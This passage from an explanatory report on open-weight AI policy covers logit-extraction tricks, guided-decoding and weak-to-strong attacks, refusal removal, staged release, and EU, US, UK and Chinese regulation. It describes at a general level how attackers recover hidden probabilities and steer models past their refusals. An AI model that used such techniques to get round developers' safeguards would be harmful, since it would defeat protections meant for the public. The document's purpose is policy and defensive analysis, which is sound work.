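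Showing users only some of a model's token probabilities has not reliably kept the rest hidden. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a service that returned probabilities for at most five tokens but let users raise or lower the score of any token. The smallest increase that makes a token the top choice shows how far its logit was below the highest one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) developed related methods for services that return several top probabilities. Its authors knew of no commercial model that offered full logits.

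Recovering every probability this way is slow. At ten queries per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take a million queries for one step of a response. But guidance usually needs the probabilities of only a few candidate tokens, so this slowness is not a dependable barrier. A provider can block this method by removing the option to adjust scores.

Even a complete limit leaves best-of-N, and also blockwise selection if the service lets customers continue a partial response.

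These limits also hinder legitimate uses. The detoxification of GPT-3 described earlier used the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, and estimating how often a model gives very rare harmful answers requires the probabilities of whole responses. Finlayson and colleagues point out that full outputs also let outsiders detect some changes to a model and identify which model produced an output. They argue that providers could treat this openness as a feature, because it makes providers more accountable.

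### Choosing which models to publish

A developer that releases weights can still choose which ones to release. This choice can make some guided attacks harder, but attackers can often use other developers' models instead.

Withholding the base model prevents emulated disalignment of that model, because the attack uses the base model to write the text. Withholding base models of every size would also remove one source of guides for weak-to-strong attacks. But small chat models with their refusals removed are much better guides, and an attacker who wants a base model can download another developer's. Withholding base models would also hinder research considerably. Much of the evidence that refusals are concentrated in the opening words of a response comes from comparing base and chat models, and researchers use base models to test new kinds of training.

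Withholding **small versions that share a vocabulary** with the larger model would deny an attacker a ready-made pair of guides for it. But people with ordinary computers would have no version to run, and researchers with small budgets would lose a cheap way to test ideas. It would also remove a defence, because speculative sampling needs a small model with a matching vocabulary. The protection is weak because researchers have cut a 1.3-billion-parameter guide out of Llama 2 7B, and byte-level conversion has allowed OLMo models to steer Llama.

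**Staged release.** AISI describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open, in which a developer watches how people use a model at each stage before going further. The developer could start with a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them last. Until then, the public couldn't run attacks that need logits or weights, and testers would have time to try them. Researchers outside the selected group would have to wait. If another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay would achieve little. Publishing the weights is also irreversible. AISI notes that a developer can later stop offering downloads, but this only slows the model's spread and doesn't recall it.

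**Hosting only the most capable model.** This protects most against guided attacks, because guidance can draw out only what the target model knows, and the developer's published models know less. However, outside researchers could not examine the strongest model's internal signals or repeat an experiment on a version they know is unchanged. The protection lasts only as long as the developer's lead over the best downloadable model, which Raschka's comparison put at about three months. AISI treats the equivalent gap in cybersecurity as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

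### What public bodies and developers say

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements, unless they are among the most powerful. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to keep the technical documentation that other developers must keep for authorities and for companies that build on their models. Developers outside the EU may also be exempt from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and it must not be monetised. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

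The exemptions do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

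The rules place few duties on people who modify a model. Someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less than that, and guided decoding doesn't change the model. In practice, the original developer has to consider such attacks before release.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt from the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models. The government has been stricter with some hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality,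 so it temporarily disabled both models worldwide. A developer can't disable a model this way once other people have downloaded its weights.

China's position is also mixed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

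The UK's AISI considers two measures especially important for open-weight models: careful selection of training data, and audits by testers with full access to the model. It presents this as the best guess of its technical researchers. The audits should estimate the worst harm a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, since tests of the unmodified model miss that risk. AISI also lists withholding the weights as an option for systems that are too dangerous.

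Developers publish less about their own decisions. AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering harmful training data, but that they have not published details of their methods and results. Some evidence suggests that testing a model before release can affect whether its developer releases the weights. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift quotes an assessment that a Meta model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after it reached a high-risk threshold without safeguards.

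### The arguments for openness and restriction

Supporters of open weights argue that people should be able to control the technology they depend on. AISI lists several practical benefits. A hospital or company can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer and adapt it to a particular task. The developer can't alter or withdraw it later. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

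Openness also helps safety research, because outsiders can look for weaknesses that the developer missed. Many of the experiments on refusals would have been impossible without access to logits or weights. Hiding these makes a model harder to attack, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to test the model's safety.

The economic argument is about competition. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) says that American leadership in AI will depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to that leadership. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world share and adapt models.

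Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a safety argument for the same policy. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority rather than cede the field. Safer models would reduce accidental harm if people switched to them, but they would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker could keep using the least protected model available.

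The case for restricting model weights is that releasing them is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which rejects a simple choice between open and closed, warns that developers can't recall released models and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards. Competition and lower prices don't make up for the developer's lost ability to fix a weakness, ban an abusive customer or shut the model down. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, the harm from one determined user might outweigh the benefits to everyone else.

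The strength of each argument depends on what a particular release would add. If equally capable models are already available, withholding another one gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. The case for waiting is much stronger if the model would be the first downloadable one with a dangerous ability. A developer can check this before release by measuring what the model can do without its refusals and comparing that with what downloadable models can already do.
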